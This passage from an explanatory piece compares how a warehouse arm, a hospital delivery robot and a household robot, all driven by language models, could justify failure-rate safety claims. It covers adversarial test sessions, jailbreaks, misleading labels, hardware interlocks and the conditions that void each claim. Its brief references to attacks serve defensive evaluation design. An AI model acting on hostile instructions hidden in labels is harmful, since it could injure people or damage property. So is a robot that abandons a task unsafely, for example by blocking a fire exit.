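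| Tries | Ten typed instructions a month before a lockout, and 100 labels | 20 at the robot, after practice on a copy | 50 at the robot, after practice on a copy |
| Outcome measured | Damage over $100, or movement while the gate is open | Injury, medicine given to the wrong person, or an exit blocked for 30 seconds | Injury to a person or pet, damage over $50, or a door opened to a stranger |
| Claim | Damage in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, including hostile ones, and no movement while the gate is open | Any of these in fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary deliveries and 1 in 100 attack sessions | Any of these in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks from cooperative users, with attack results reported separately |
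| Void if | Staff bypass the gate switch, or the company adds voice control | The robot gets an arm or new routes, or a jailbreak that works on it appears online | The robot gains new skills, or the home is unlike those tested |

A change of model or sensors would void all three claims until the manufacturer repeated the relevant tests.

In the warehouse, a switch on the gate cuts power to the motors when anyone enters, so protection from injury doesn't depend on the language model. The company can include hostile tasks in its rate because it knows how many tasks the robot performs and limits each worker to ten tries. Suppose the arm packs 25,000 boxes a month. If one malicious worker caused damage on all ten tries, that would be 0.04% of the month's tasks, which is the entire allowance left after 5,000 clean runs. There would be no allowance left for damage caused by misleading labels, so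 the company should probably let the arm read labels only as addresses.

The hospital needs separate rates because it doesn't know how many visitors are hostile. If a hired team ran 300 attack sessions without a success, that would support the claim about attacks, but only for attackers of similar skill. A limit of 1 in 1,000 is far too lax for serious injuries. To show by testing alone that serious injuries occur in fewer than 1 in a million deliveries, the hospital would need about 3 million deliveries without one. With 100 robots each making 50 deliveries a day, that would take 600 days. The hospital should instead rely on low speed, soft bumpers and force limits, which engineers can test directly.

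Testers in the hospital also have to keep measuring after the robot refuses an instruction or abandons a delivery, because a robot that locks out a suspicious visitor and then stops in front of a fire exit has still caused harm. Tsai and colleagues make the same point about household robots, which may be holding a full container when they abandon a task and still have to put it down safely.

The claim for the home is the weakest. Tsai and colleagues want household robots to protect people, animals and property even in unfamiliar situations, but they don't require protection against unrestricted compromise, and they assume that nothing can bypass the robot's safety mechanism. They also leave out privacy violations unless these lead to physical harm. Each of these limits could exclude attacks by an abusive partner who has the owner's password and months to experiment. The manufacturer should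 state this exclusion beside the 1 in 1,000 figure, so that someone who lives with such a partner doesn't mistake the figure for a promise of protection.

The conditions that void the claim are also harder to write for a home. A warehouse operator can repeat the tests whenever a shelf is moved, but a family moves chairs, toys and hot drinks all day. If any change of layout voided the claim, it would usually lapse within hours. The manufacturer instead has to test the robot in a range of homes and describe that range. If the range includes only homes without open fires, for example, the claim lapses when a family installs a wood stove.
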